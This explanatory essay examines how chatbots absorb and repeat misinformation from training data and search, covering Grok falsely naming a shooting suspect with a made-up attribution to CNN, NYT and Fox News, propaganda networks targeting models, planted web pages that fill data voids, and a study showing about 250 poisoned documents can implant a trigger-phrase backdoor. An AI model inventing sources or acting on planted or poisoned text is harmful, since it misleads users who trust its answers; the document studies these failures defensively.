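Grok also told users that a particular Utah Democrat was the alleged gunman. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, reproduces the answer, which began "Based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". The man had nothing to do with the shooting. *Fact-checking false claims about shooter's identity in Charlie Kirk shooting* (Abels, Tuquero and Briceño, 2025) reports that the authorities had not named a suspect by late afternoon the next day. Since the rumour was already spreading, Grok probably took the name from posts and invented the attribution. The attribution made the answer worse than a copied rumour, because it made a claim with no known basis look as if three separate organisations had reported it, and a user who distrusts anonymous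 posts may well trust three large newsrooms.

Choosing better documents would help with the fake article and with old text. It would help much less when a model misreads a video or makes up a citation, because the documents did not cause the mistake.

### What changed after a correction appeared

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether publishing a correction helps. Over five months, Full Fact (2026) asked versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok about false claims and fake or mislabelled pictures circulating online, before and after it published its own checks. It lists 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after, and one entry can cover several models. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so these counts do not provide an error rate or measure how much the checks helped.

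The individual cases are more informative. In four of them, Full Fact lists which models were wrong at each stage.

| False claim | Wrong before the check | Still wrong after it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-generated image of Earth was a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok, ChatGPT | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| A fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant was real | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok, ChatGPT | Grok |
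| A video of a September 2025 march in Britain showed a march in May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| An AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest was real | Grok | Grok |

Across these four claims, the list has 12 wrong answers before publication and five after. This selection understates the improvement, because at least one model stayed wrong on each claim, while most of the earlier errors have no counterpart in the later list. But chatbots' answers vary from one attempt to the next and developers update the models, so some of the change over five months might have happened without any check. In the later list, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini version tested, accounts for two of the six errors, and Grok for three.

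Most of the claims concerned pictures and videos, which may explain why a published correction didn't always work. A chatbot can use Full Fact's article on the human chain only if it recognises that the picture it is given is the one the article describes. If it judges the picture by its appearance and never searches, it won't find the correction. A death toll or a name is easier to look up, so these results may not apply to claims made in words.

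### Slow errors in scholarship

Errors spread within hours in breaking news, but they can also spread over decades in fields where authors have plenty of time. According to a well-known story, a nineteenth-century chemist misplaced a decimal point, and people believed for decades that spinach contained ten times as much iron as it does. Ole Bjørn Rekdal's *Academic urban legends* (2014) traces this story through the literature. An important link was a 1981 article in the *British Medical Journal*, in which the physician Terence Hamblin told the story without giving a source. Later authors cited Hamblin, including one in an article on how careless citation spreads false data. The criminologist Mike Sutton looked for the misplaced decimal point in 2010 and found no evidence that it had ever existed.

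So the correction was itself an unsourced claim. It had the features that make people trust a correction, since it came later than the belief it contradicted, named a mechanism, and let readers feel they knew better. A system that always preferred the debunking to the original claim would have adopted the decimal-point story. The spinach case also shows that a citation guarantees little, because a reader who followed the footnotes would have ended at Hamblin, who cited no source.

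Steven Greenberg's *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) traced the spread of a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages those muscles. Greenberg collected 242 papers on the claim and the 675 citations between them. Of the ten early papers with original data, four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten, an average of about 50 each, compared with about two for each of the other six.

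The rest of the growth came mostly from papers without new data on the question. Greenberg counted 220,553 paths that a reader could follow from one paper to another through citations supporting the claim. The number of paths grows much faster than the number of papers. If a review cites four experiments and 25 later papers cite the review, those 29 citations create 100 paths from the later papers to the experiments, without any new experiment. Some authors also cited a hypothesis as if it were a finding.

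Greenberg's map shows that the number of papers asserting the claim about amyloid was a very poor guide to the evidence, though it does not prove the claim false. Unlike the outlets in the fire example, the authors who repeated the claim were specialists who could have read all ten data papers in a few days. Hardly anyone cited the contrary results, even though these were in print, unlike the results of the drug trials that nobody wrote up.

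When a journal retracts a paper, it formally withdraws its support for it. A retraction usually undercuts the paper's claim, removing the evidence for it without showing that it is false, as the agency's admission of a miscount would have done. It adds one notice to the corpus, while the paper, the press coverage and the later papers that cite it all remain.

In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (2025), Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to assess the quality of 217 papers, 30 times each. The papers had all been widely discussed online and had either been retracted or attracted other serious concerns. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores. The researchers then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted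 papers was true. About two thirds of the answers were yes or leaned towards yes, including answers about at least one claim that researchers had shown to be false more than ten years earlier.

The first result is more informative, because a retraction is a plain fact about a paper and the model missed it every time. The second is harder to interpret, since a retracted paper can contain true statements. Both results come from a small model that is now old. A system that searches a database of retractions before answering could do much better on the first task, but it would still have to detect claims from retracted papers that are repeated in later papers citing them.

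### Facts that change

Unlike the figure of 12 deaths, which was never right, some majority answers were right when people wrote them but later became outdated. One of the six errors that Full Fact recorded after publication may be an example. A Grok response said that Zohran Mamdani was not mayor of New York, although he had taken office in January 2026.

The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of a function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed, all lie on one line. For 167 years every accurate text called the hypothesis unproved. As late as August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* stated that no one had proved or disproved it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude.

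Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Their members compiled the 17 million lines and used two separate tools to confirm that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, in a form that experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the whole proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

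Text about the proof went out of date almost immediately. At 20:00 UTC on 20 November, the Straits Times article *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026) reported that nobody had independently verified it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that an independently written checker had accepted the full proof about an hour earlier, and that the communities' certificate followed within 18 hours. A model that retrieved only the newspaper article would still describe the result as unconfirmed.

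One certificate can rightly outweigh all the earlier texts because the two do not conflict. A textbook from 1990 that calls the hypothesis unproved is correct about 1990. Its author would have written the same sentence whether or not a proof was going to appear in November 2026, so for the question of whether a proof exists now, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{1990 text says "unproved"} \mid \text{proof found in 2026})}{P(\text{1990 text says "unproved"} \mid \text{no proof found in 2026})} = 1.$$

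Ten thousand such texts leave the odds unchanged, because $1^{10{,}000} = 1$. This would be true even if their authors had all worked independently, so copying is not the cause of the problem.

The old texts record more than a century of failed attempts, which is a good reason to doubt any announcement of a proof. Suppose that only one announcement in 10,000 is right, and that a wrong proof would pass all the checks once in 100 million times. Since a correct proof nearly always passes, the odds that a proof is correct after passing the checks are about 10,000 to one. This depends on the checks rarely passing a wrong proof, so it matters that different people wrote the checkers. Newspaper reports of the certificate add almost no evidence, for the same reason that the forty reprints added none to the wire story.

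The majority of texts would take a long time to change. If people had written about the hypothesis at a steady rate since 1859, and every new text now gave the right answer, that answer would reach a majority in 2193. Growth in publishing shortens the wait. If the number of texts on a subject doubles every ten years, the new texts outnumber the old after ten years, whatever the subject's age.

Outdated text can also affect what a model attempts. Anthropic reported in August that Claude at first doubted it could make headway on the Riemann hypothesis. After some encouragement, it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic suggested that Claude's initial doubt might have come from training that taught it how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. That would fit a corpus written mostly about weaker systems.

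A later text deserves more weight when its author had evidence that earlier authors lacked, such as a coroner's examination or a checked proof. Newer texts are not always more accurate. The Crabtree article was newer than the footage that contradicted it, and Hamblin's story was newer than the belief it claimed to correct. The date that matters is when someone gathered the information, which can be long before publication. If an anniversary article reprinted the figure 12 a year after the fire, its information would still come from the first morning, and the coroner's finding should outweigh it.

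## Coordinated narratives and questions that few reliable sources cover

The news agency's reporter tried to count the dead in the fire and made an honest mistake. A coordinated narrative is a claim that parties acting together publish in many places so that it looks widely confirmed. Suppose a group with a grudge against the building's owner had set up forty websites and reported 12 deaths on all of them. The corpus would look much the same, but unlike the agency's report, the forty sites would be no evidence of the death toll, because the group would have published 12 whatever had happened.

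Campaigns also hide that their reports share an origin. They spread a claim across sites with different names and languages, and benefit when an outsider repeats it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited a pro-Kremlin network's sites. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, calls this laundering, since Wikipedia readers may not notice where the claim came from.

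Campaign text can reach a model's answers through retrieval or training. A page in the search results can affect answers within hours of publication. The answer often cites the page, and the developer can block the site. Text in the training data has no effect until a new model comes out. Answers then carry no citation, and removing the text's influence may require retraining the model. A false answer without a citation could have come from retrieval or training, which has confused much of the argument about Russian propaganda in chatbots.

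### Two audits of the Pravda network

The main case in that argument is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the network started in April 2022 and that the French government agency Viginum identified it in February 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them. One of its English sites had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the operators were probably writing for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

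The evidence for this intention is circumstantial. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow. He told a conference in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Dougan is known for other fake news sites, and a campaign may have few readers because it is bad at attracting them.

NewsGuard put 15 of the network's false claims to ten chatbots, each in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in about 33% of answers, refuted it in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%. Seven weeks after NewsGuard published, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported their own test in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and reached a much less alarming conclusion.

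| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 (each chatbot answered each question eight times) |
| What counts as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 151 (33%) | 21 (5%) |
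| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

Much of the gap probably comes from the prompts, a third of which were designed to produce falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this because some real users have agendas and some are propagandists. That is a good reason to test such prompts, but an average over all three kinds does not tell an ordinary user what to expect. Still, the hostile prompts do not explain the whole gap. When NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, a claim that came from a staged video, four of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. Six repeated the false claim that President Zelensky had banned Trump's app, Truth Social, when NewsGuard asked why he had banned it.

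Differences in how answers were coded explain less of the gap. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a warning, but Alyukov and colleagues did not. Their appendices list 20 answers that linked to Pravda sites while describing "conflicting reports" or an unverified claim. If all 20 had counted as repeats, the rate would have risen from 5% to about 10%, still far below NewsGuard's. Timing may also matter, because five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's published report, which developers had had time to react to.

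Neither audit shows that the network caused the false answers. At least 95 of the 151 repeats that NewsGuard counted had no link to a Pravda site, although two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. In the other audit, only four of the 21 answers that confirmed a claim used a Pravda link to support it. Google's Gemini gave 14 of those 21 answers and never linked to the network, while Microsoft's Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links to it. The network republishes other outlets' stories, so a chatbot could have found the same claim at its original source. It could also have learned the claim in training or guessed.

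NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time, if non-answers count as failures. The equivalent figure in March was 52%, though NewsGuard may have tested different claims. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, adds that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites by then but still repeated the stories, citing other Russian propaganda sites instead.

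### Grooming or data voids

A data void is a question on which few reliable texts exist, so poor ones fill the search results. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed the idea for search engines, and Alyukov and colleagues use it to explain their results. Three of their questions were broad, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and mainstream journalists had covered them thoroughly. All 34 links to Pravda sites came from narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers conclude that chatbots cited the network because they found little else, and that there is little evidence of successful grooming.

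The pattern fits their explanation but supports it only weakly. Thirteen questions and four chatbots make 52 combinations, and the eight repetitions of each add little evidence, because most chatbots gave nearly the same answer every time. All 34 links came from five of the 52 combinations. If the five had been picked at random, there would be about a 25% chance that none involved a broad question. The paper's statistical test finds a significant effect of narrow questions, but it uses all 416 answers, including the repetitions. The effigy story also fits the theory poorly. It accounts for six of the links, and NewsGuard describes it as widely debunked, so reliable text on it did exist.

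A flood of propaganda would also make links cluster on narrow questions, because campaign pages are most likely to reach the top of the search results when nobody else has written about the question. Grooming through training data would instead produce false answers with no links, which neither audit could trace.

A campaign can also create the data void it fills. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported the death of a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. According to Sadeghi, the Danish Defence Command denied having such an instructor, but several chatbots repeated the story. No reliable reporting on Hansen could have existed beforehand because the campaign had made him up, so the case is both a data void and manipulation.

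In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created data voids to see how little text it takes to fill one. They invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft are always red, and published one web page for each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which gave 504 answers. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers. The rate was 42% for the 41 pages that search engines could find more easily and zero for the other 15.

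Only 27% of the answers that used or cited a planted page included a warning about it. Asking sceptically made little difference to whether the page surfaced (28% of answers, compared with 31% for neutral questions), but it made a warning more likely (41% compared with 16%). The questions contained the claim's key terms, so these rates apply to people who already have the claim in mind. The rates would probably be lower for a subject that many people write about. When the researchers attached an invented claim to a heavily covered news story, it surfaced in one answer out of nine, but this is weak evidence because they tested only one such claim.

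So a campaign can mislead a chatbot with a single page if nobody else has covered the topic. The number of articles may still matter when some reliable text exists. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are sparse. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports this finding and describes a new audit by NPR and NewsGuard.

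A July 2026 study tested six chatbots on 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. For each claim, it used one neutral prompt and one that assumed the claim was true, but no hostile prompts. The chatbots refuted the claims about three quarters of the time. NewsGuard's figure in March 2025 was 48%, but the prompts, claims and chatbots were all different, so the real improvement may be smaller than the gap between the two figures. Chatbots also left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above those results left them unchallenged most often.

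Google objected that the questions were unusual and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. One of Meta AI's answers illustrates the disagreement. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, but it came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. NPR did not count such answers as refutations, which seems right, because a user who stopped after the first paragraph would have believed that Le Point had reported the story.

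### Campaign text in training data

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies much of the text that developers train models on. In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported that the archive held about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if all 40,000 were in one monthly release, they would make up only about one in 50,000 of its roughly two billion items. But they could be most of the text on a question that few others write about.

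A page in the archive may not end up in a model's training data, because developers filter the text and remove duplicates before training. DFRLab therefore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of a known article to see whether it would continue with the rest.

| Material | Copies or pages in Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
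|---|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 about US-backed laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Pravda network, in English | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not testable, as most of it postdates the model's training data |

The comparison suggests that many copies of one text leave a stronger trace than many different pages, but it is not a controlled test. Meta may have filtered out the Doppelgänger site, and other websites may have carried the RT article. Word-for-word reproduction is also weak evidence of what a model would tell a user. A model that continues an RT article in RT's words was probably trained on it, but when asked whether the laboratories made weapons, it may draw on other text and say no. DFRLab concludes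 that propaganda has already compromised training data, but its results show only that the data contains propaganda, not whether this affects answers. DFRLab also notes that the Llama model is about two generations old.

The best evidence of an effect on models' answers comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of an open training set for passages that overlapped with articles the state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular leaders or institutions. They then gave a small open model, Llama 2 13B, extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Extra training on ordinary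 Chinese web text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

This experiment shows that training on campaign text can change a model's answers. It measured how favourable the answers were, rather than changes in facts such as a death toll. In one example that comes close to a factual change, the original model called China an autocracy and the retrained model denied it. The experiment also concentrated the articles at the end of training, while in commercial training they would be scattered among trillions of words. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how closely their experiment matches commercial training.

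A campaign's share of a corpus can also grow because other publishers leave. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted the pages of state-run and public broadcasters and news agencies in English web crawls. State-controlled outlets supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Most of the recent increase occurred because independent outlets stopped letting crawlers copy their sites. State and public media together fell from 0.36% of all pages to 0.19%, so the state-controlled outlets' share of the whole corpus rose only slightly, from about 0.14% to 0.18%, while the independent outlets' share fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

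Those figures use 2025 ratings of state control for every year, so they count Voice of America, which the raters reclassified in 2025, as controlled throughout. With 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%. The count also leaves out private newspapers, so it does not show that propaganda dominates English-language news. State outlets matter much more in languages with little text online. Li and colleagues found that state and public media supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages, and that more than half of those media pages came from controlled outlets.

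### What the 250-document study measured

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of models with up to 13 billion weights. People often cite it as proof that propaganda can easily corrupt a model, and DFRLab summarises it as showing that 250 malicious documents can compromise the answers of even very large models. The Llama model that DFRLab tested has about thirty times as many weights as the largest model in the study.

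The researchers mixed documents into the training data in which random text followed a rare trigger phrase. With about 250 such documents in the data, a model produced gibberish when it encountered the phrase and wrote normally otherwise. The number needed stayed roughly the same for larger models, even though they trained on much more text. This matters for security because a tiny share of the corpus can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

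This result shows little about changing what a model states as fact, so the figure of 250 documents is not an estimate of how much propaganda that would take. Only the planted documents contained the trigger phrase, so the model learned what follows it from them alone. A false claim about a real event usually appears alongside text that contradicts it. If 250 documents gave the death toll of a well-known fire as 12 and 10,000 gave it as 9, the false figure would appear in only 2.4% of them. Models do not simply count, as we saw, but a model that matched the corpus would still answer 9. The result is more relevant to a claim like the one about Jepp Hansen, which no other text contradicted at first. Even then, the researchers tested only whether the model produced gibberish after a trigger phrase, not whether it would assert a falsehood in reply to an ordinary question.

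### Remedies for a void and for a campaign

The remedy for a data void is good text on the question. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines work with reputable news organisations to fill voids in advance, and that they pass warnings about thin coverage on to chatbots. One good article can help a lot in a void, because a system that reads ten search results will probably read both the article and the single bad page. It helps much less against a flood of campaign pages. A system that read ten pages at random from a set of forty campaign pages and one accurate page would miss the accurate one about three quarters of the time. Writing in advance also requires guessing what people will ask, and nobody could have guessed that they would ask about Jepp Hansen.

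Developers need to detect a coordinated campaign's text and filter it out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the model's training data and filtering Russian-language text by topic. Blocking sites is simpler, but the network keeps adding new ones, and the outlets it copies remain. Copies also end up on ordinary sites. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state text came from a known government or news site, so a list of such sites would have missed most of them. Filtering by topic can catch more, but it risks removing honest articles on the same subject. Developers can also try to detect collusion between sources by looking for sites that behave as if one party controls them.

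NewsGuard sells AI companies refutations of false claims and lists of the sites behind them, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. Combining the two remedies makes sense because filtering out false reports does not supply accurate ones. If a filter removed all forty of the group's websites before anyone else had written about the fire, a search would find nothing about it. A model should then answer that it does not know how many people died, and it could not give the right number until somebody published the coroner's finding.

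## What a model learns from contradictory training text

Even after filtering, a training corpus contains plenty of false text, including some propaganda, often alongside texts that contradict it. Nothing in the text reliably marks which version is true. The number of texts supporting each version strongly affects which one a model repeats, as do the kind of error, the style of the text and the stage of training at which it appears.

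### Why training rewards matching the corpus

Suppose that 100 training texts contain the words "The number of people who died in the fire was", and that 80 of them continue with 12 and 20 with 9. If a model gives 12 a probability of $p$ and 9 the remaining $1-p$, its average penalty is

$$-0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p).$$

The penalty is lowest where $0.8/p = 0.2/(1-p)$, which means $p = 0.8$.

| Probability given to 12 | Probability given to 9 | Average penalty |
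|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.69 |

The model in the last row is almost certain of the true figure, and it has by far the highest penalty. Training would push it back towards 12.

What users see also depends on how the system turns probabilities into text. If it draws each answer at random according to the probabilities, about 80% of users get the figure 12. If it always picks the most probable answer, all users get 12, even though the majority for that figure in the corpus is only 80%.

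Real models depart from this simple picture partly because texts rarely begin with exactly the same words. Suppose 50 of the 100 texts are news reports and 50 are forum posts, and 48 of the news reports and 32 of the forum posts give the figure 12. A model that can tell the two kinds apart does best by giving 12 a probability of 0.96 after news-like text and 0.64 after forum-like text. This lowers its average penalty from 0.50 to 0.41. Its answer to a question then depends on which kind of text the question resembles.

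A model also uses the same weights for every subject. Learning a rule that predicts thousands of texts, such as how to multiply, lowers the penalty on all of them, while the model has to memorise separately each error that follows no rule. This could favour true answers in subjects like arithmetic, where they follow from shared rules. It helps much less with the death toll of one fire, which no rule predicts.

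### TruthfulQA and the larger models of 2021

If training rewards matching the corpus, larger models might repeat popular falsehoods more often because they match it more closely. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this with 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. In the paper, an "imitative falsehood" is a false answer that the model's training text makes likely. The paper distinguishes these from ordinary mistakes, such as getting a long multiplication wrong, which should become rarer as models improve.

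The best model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

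Two features of the test could have made larger models seem less truthful than smaller ones. The scoring counted "no comment" as truthful, so small models could do well by saying little. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose between set answers. Lin and colleagues had also discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which made the test harder for that model in particular. They had not done this for another family, GPT-Neo/J, and its largest model was still 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia, larger models did better, as usual. The size effect was therefore probably due to the misconceptions the questions targeted and not to the form of the questions.

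The pattern did not last. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a post introducing a revised version of the test, reports that the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now often score highest. Lin and colleagues had expected further training to help more than size alone, and developers have since trained models much more heavily after pretraining. The reversal fits their expectation, but the newer models also differ in size and training text, so it is unclear which change caused it.

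High scores on TruthfulQA are also hard to interpret. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The revised version offers only two answers, but *judging by the cover*, a University of Utah project page, describes using six surface features, including negation, hedging and word count, to tell true answers from false ones. Low scores can mislead too. *TriEval* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 0% because it wrote explanations instead of the single letter the scoring required. The small models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B scored 40% and 63% on the same test, with widely repeated myths causing most of the errors, but these two figures are rough because the test had only 30 questions. TruthfulQA remains good evidence of how models behaved in 2021, but it is weak evidence of how often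 a current model repeats a common falsehood.

### Scattered errors and consistent errors

TruthfulQA could not show how the training text led to a particular answer, because nobody had controlled what the models were trained on. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov controlled the text by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems. Each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition the errors were random, so $6x + 15 - 4x$ might come out as $2x + 11$ instead of $2x + 15$. In another, the errors followed a single false rule for each type of problem, such as always expanding $a(b+c)$ as $ab + c$.

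Researchers usually test such a model by checking whether it gives the right answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this can be misleading. Suppose a model puts half its probability on the right answer and splits the other half among five wrong ones. The right answer wins every comparison, 50% to 10%, although the model has only reproduced the mix of right and wrong in its corpus. He therefore compared the probability $c$ of the correct answer with the probabilities $w_1, \dots, w_n$ of all the wrong answers that his error generator could produce:

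$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + \dots + w_n}.$$

Since the corpus contains one correct and one wrong solution to each problem, a model that only matched frequencies would answer correctly exactly 50% of the time, however many wrong answers are possible.

| Weights in the model | Share of the right answer, random errors | Share of the right answer, one false rule | Right answer beat the corpus's random error |
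|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% of pairs |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% of pairs |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% of pairs |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% of pairs |

A model with 86 million weights gave the right answer 59.0% of the probability when the errors in its training text were random, nine points more than if it had only matched the frequencies in the text. When the errors all followed one false rule, the right answer got 48.8% and had no advantage. The usual pairwise test would have suggested a strong preference for the truth at every model size.

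Figures below 50% do not show that models favoured the false answers. The smallest models had not learned the mathematics well, so they spread probability over wrong answers that the corpus never contained. On a related corpus without any errors, the 3.5-million-weight model gave the right answer 64% of the probability, while the 86-million-weight model gave it 99.7%. For the consistent rule, the wrong solutions were also slightly shorter, which made them more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the right answer's share was 49.3% for the 86-million-weight model.

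The number of texts mattered most when the errors were consistent. In a related experiment, the smallest model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Pairwise comparison is fair here because a consistent rule allows only one wrong answer per problem.

Random errors did less damage, even in large numbers. With four different random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the frequencies in its training text would give the correct answer a probability of 20%, but the model with 86 million weights gave it 36%. The other 64% was split among the wrong answers, so the correct answer could still be the most probable one, which is usually the only one a user sees.

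The forty reprints of the wire story are consistent errors in this sense, since they all give the figure 12. If the errors had instead been independent miscounts with scattered figures, 9 might have ranked first even if only a minority of the texts gave it.

Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by consistently replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs gave the original a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs. So the training objective did not filter out consistent falsehoods in prose either.

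### What the experiments leave open

One consistent error rule was an exception, because the models still favored the right answer. The rule added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the later steps correct. The model with 86 million weights gave the right answer 55.6% of the probability, and the one with 3.5 million gave it 62.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

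How strongly a model favors the right answer may depend on how predictable the wrong answers are. In a further experiment, he kept the possible wrong answers fixed and changed how one was selected for each problem in the corpus. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the right answer's share was 55% to 57% when the selection was random and 43% to 45% when it depended on a digit in the problem. Even then, the right answer was more probable than the particular wrong answer used in the corpus. The lower share might also reflect greater uncertainty in these models' arithmetic, and the saved results are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

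The paper's title comes from an idea that Krestnikov has partly given up. He had proposed that training compresses the corpus, so models should favour whichever set of answers has the shorter description. In the paper's first version, adding a second false rule raised the right answer's success in pairwise tests from 47% to 79%, which seemed to support this. But the right answer's share of the probability barely changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the second rule had only divided the wrong answers' share. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that the preference for truth grows with the length of the false rule's description. He has also withdrawn the claims that consistent errors push the right answer below chance and that the preference for truth appears at every model size.

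The advantage over random errors is real but small. A second corpus gave almost the same result at 86 million weights (59.4%), and in that corpus the advantage appeared in models with 12 million weights or more. Commercial models are far larger than any of these, and Krestnikov makes no claims about them. His main corpora also give the truth an advantage that news does not, because one correct rule solves many problems.

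### Changing facts that a model has already learned

Developers often update a model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested whether false text at this stage can replace facts the model has already learned. They paired well-known facts with plausible falsehoods, such as that the capital of France is Marseille, not Paris, or that the atomic number of gold is 78, not 79. They wrote each version in several styles, including news, encyclopedia and forum text. They then continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on texts about 52 of these pairs, and varied how many of the texts were false.

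| False share of the new text | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

Typically, between a quarter and a third of answers matched neither version, and this proportion changed little with the dose. If it was about 30% throughout, the false version made up roughly 10%, 43% and at least 79% of the answers that matched one of the two versions, which is close to the false share of the new text. Yet the original pretraining text must have named Paris as the capital of France vastly more often than this experiment named Marseille, so if everything the models had ever read counted equally, their answers would hardly have changed. Text from the latest stage of training evidently had an influence far out of proportion to its quantity.

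Models often kept giving the right answer through a long stretch of training and then switched abruptly. When all the new text was false, a visible shift began after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. At first, the altered models could also defend their new answers fluently, for instance by explaining that helium has four protons, when it has two. So a model's coherent explanation does not show that the claim it supports is true.

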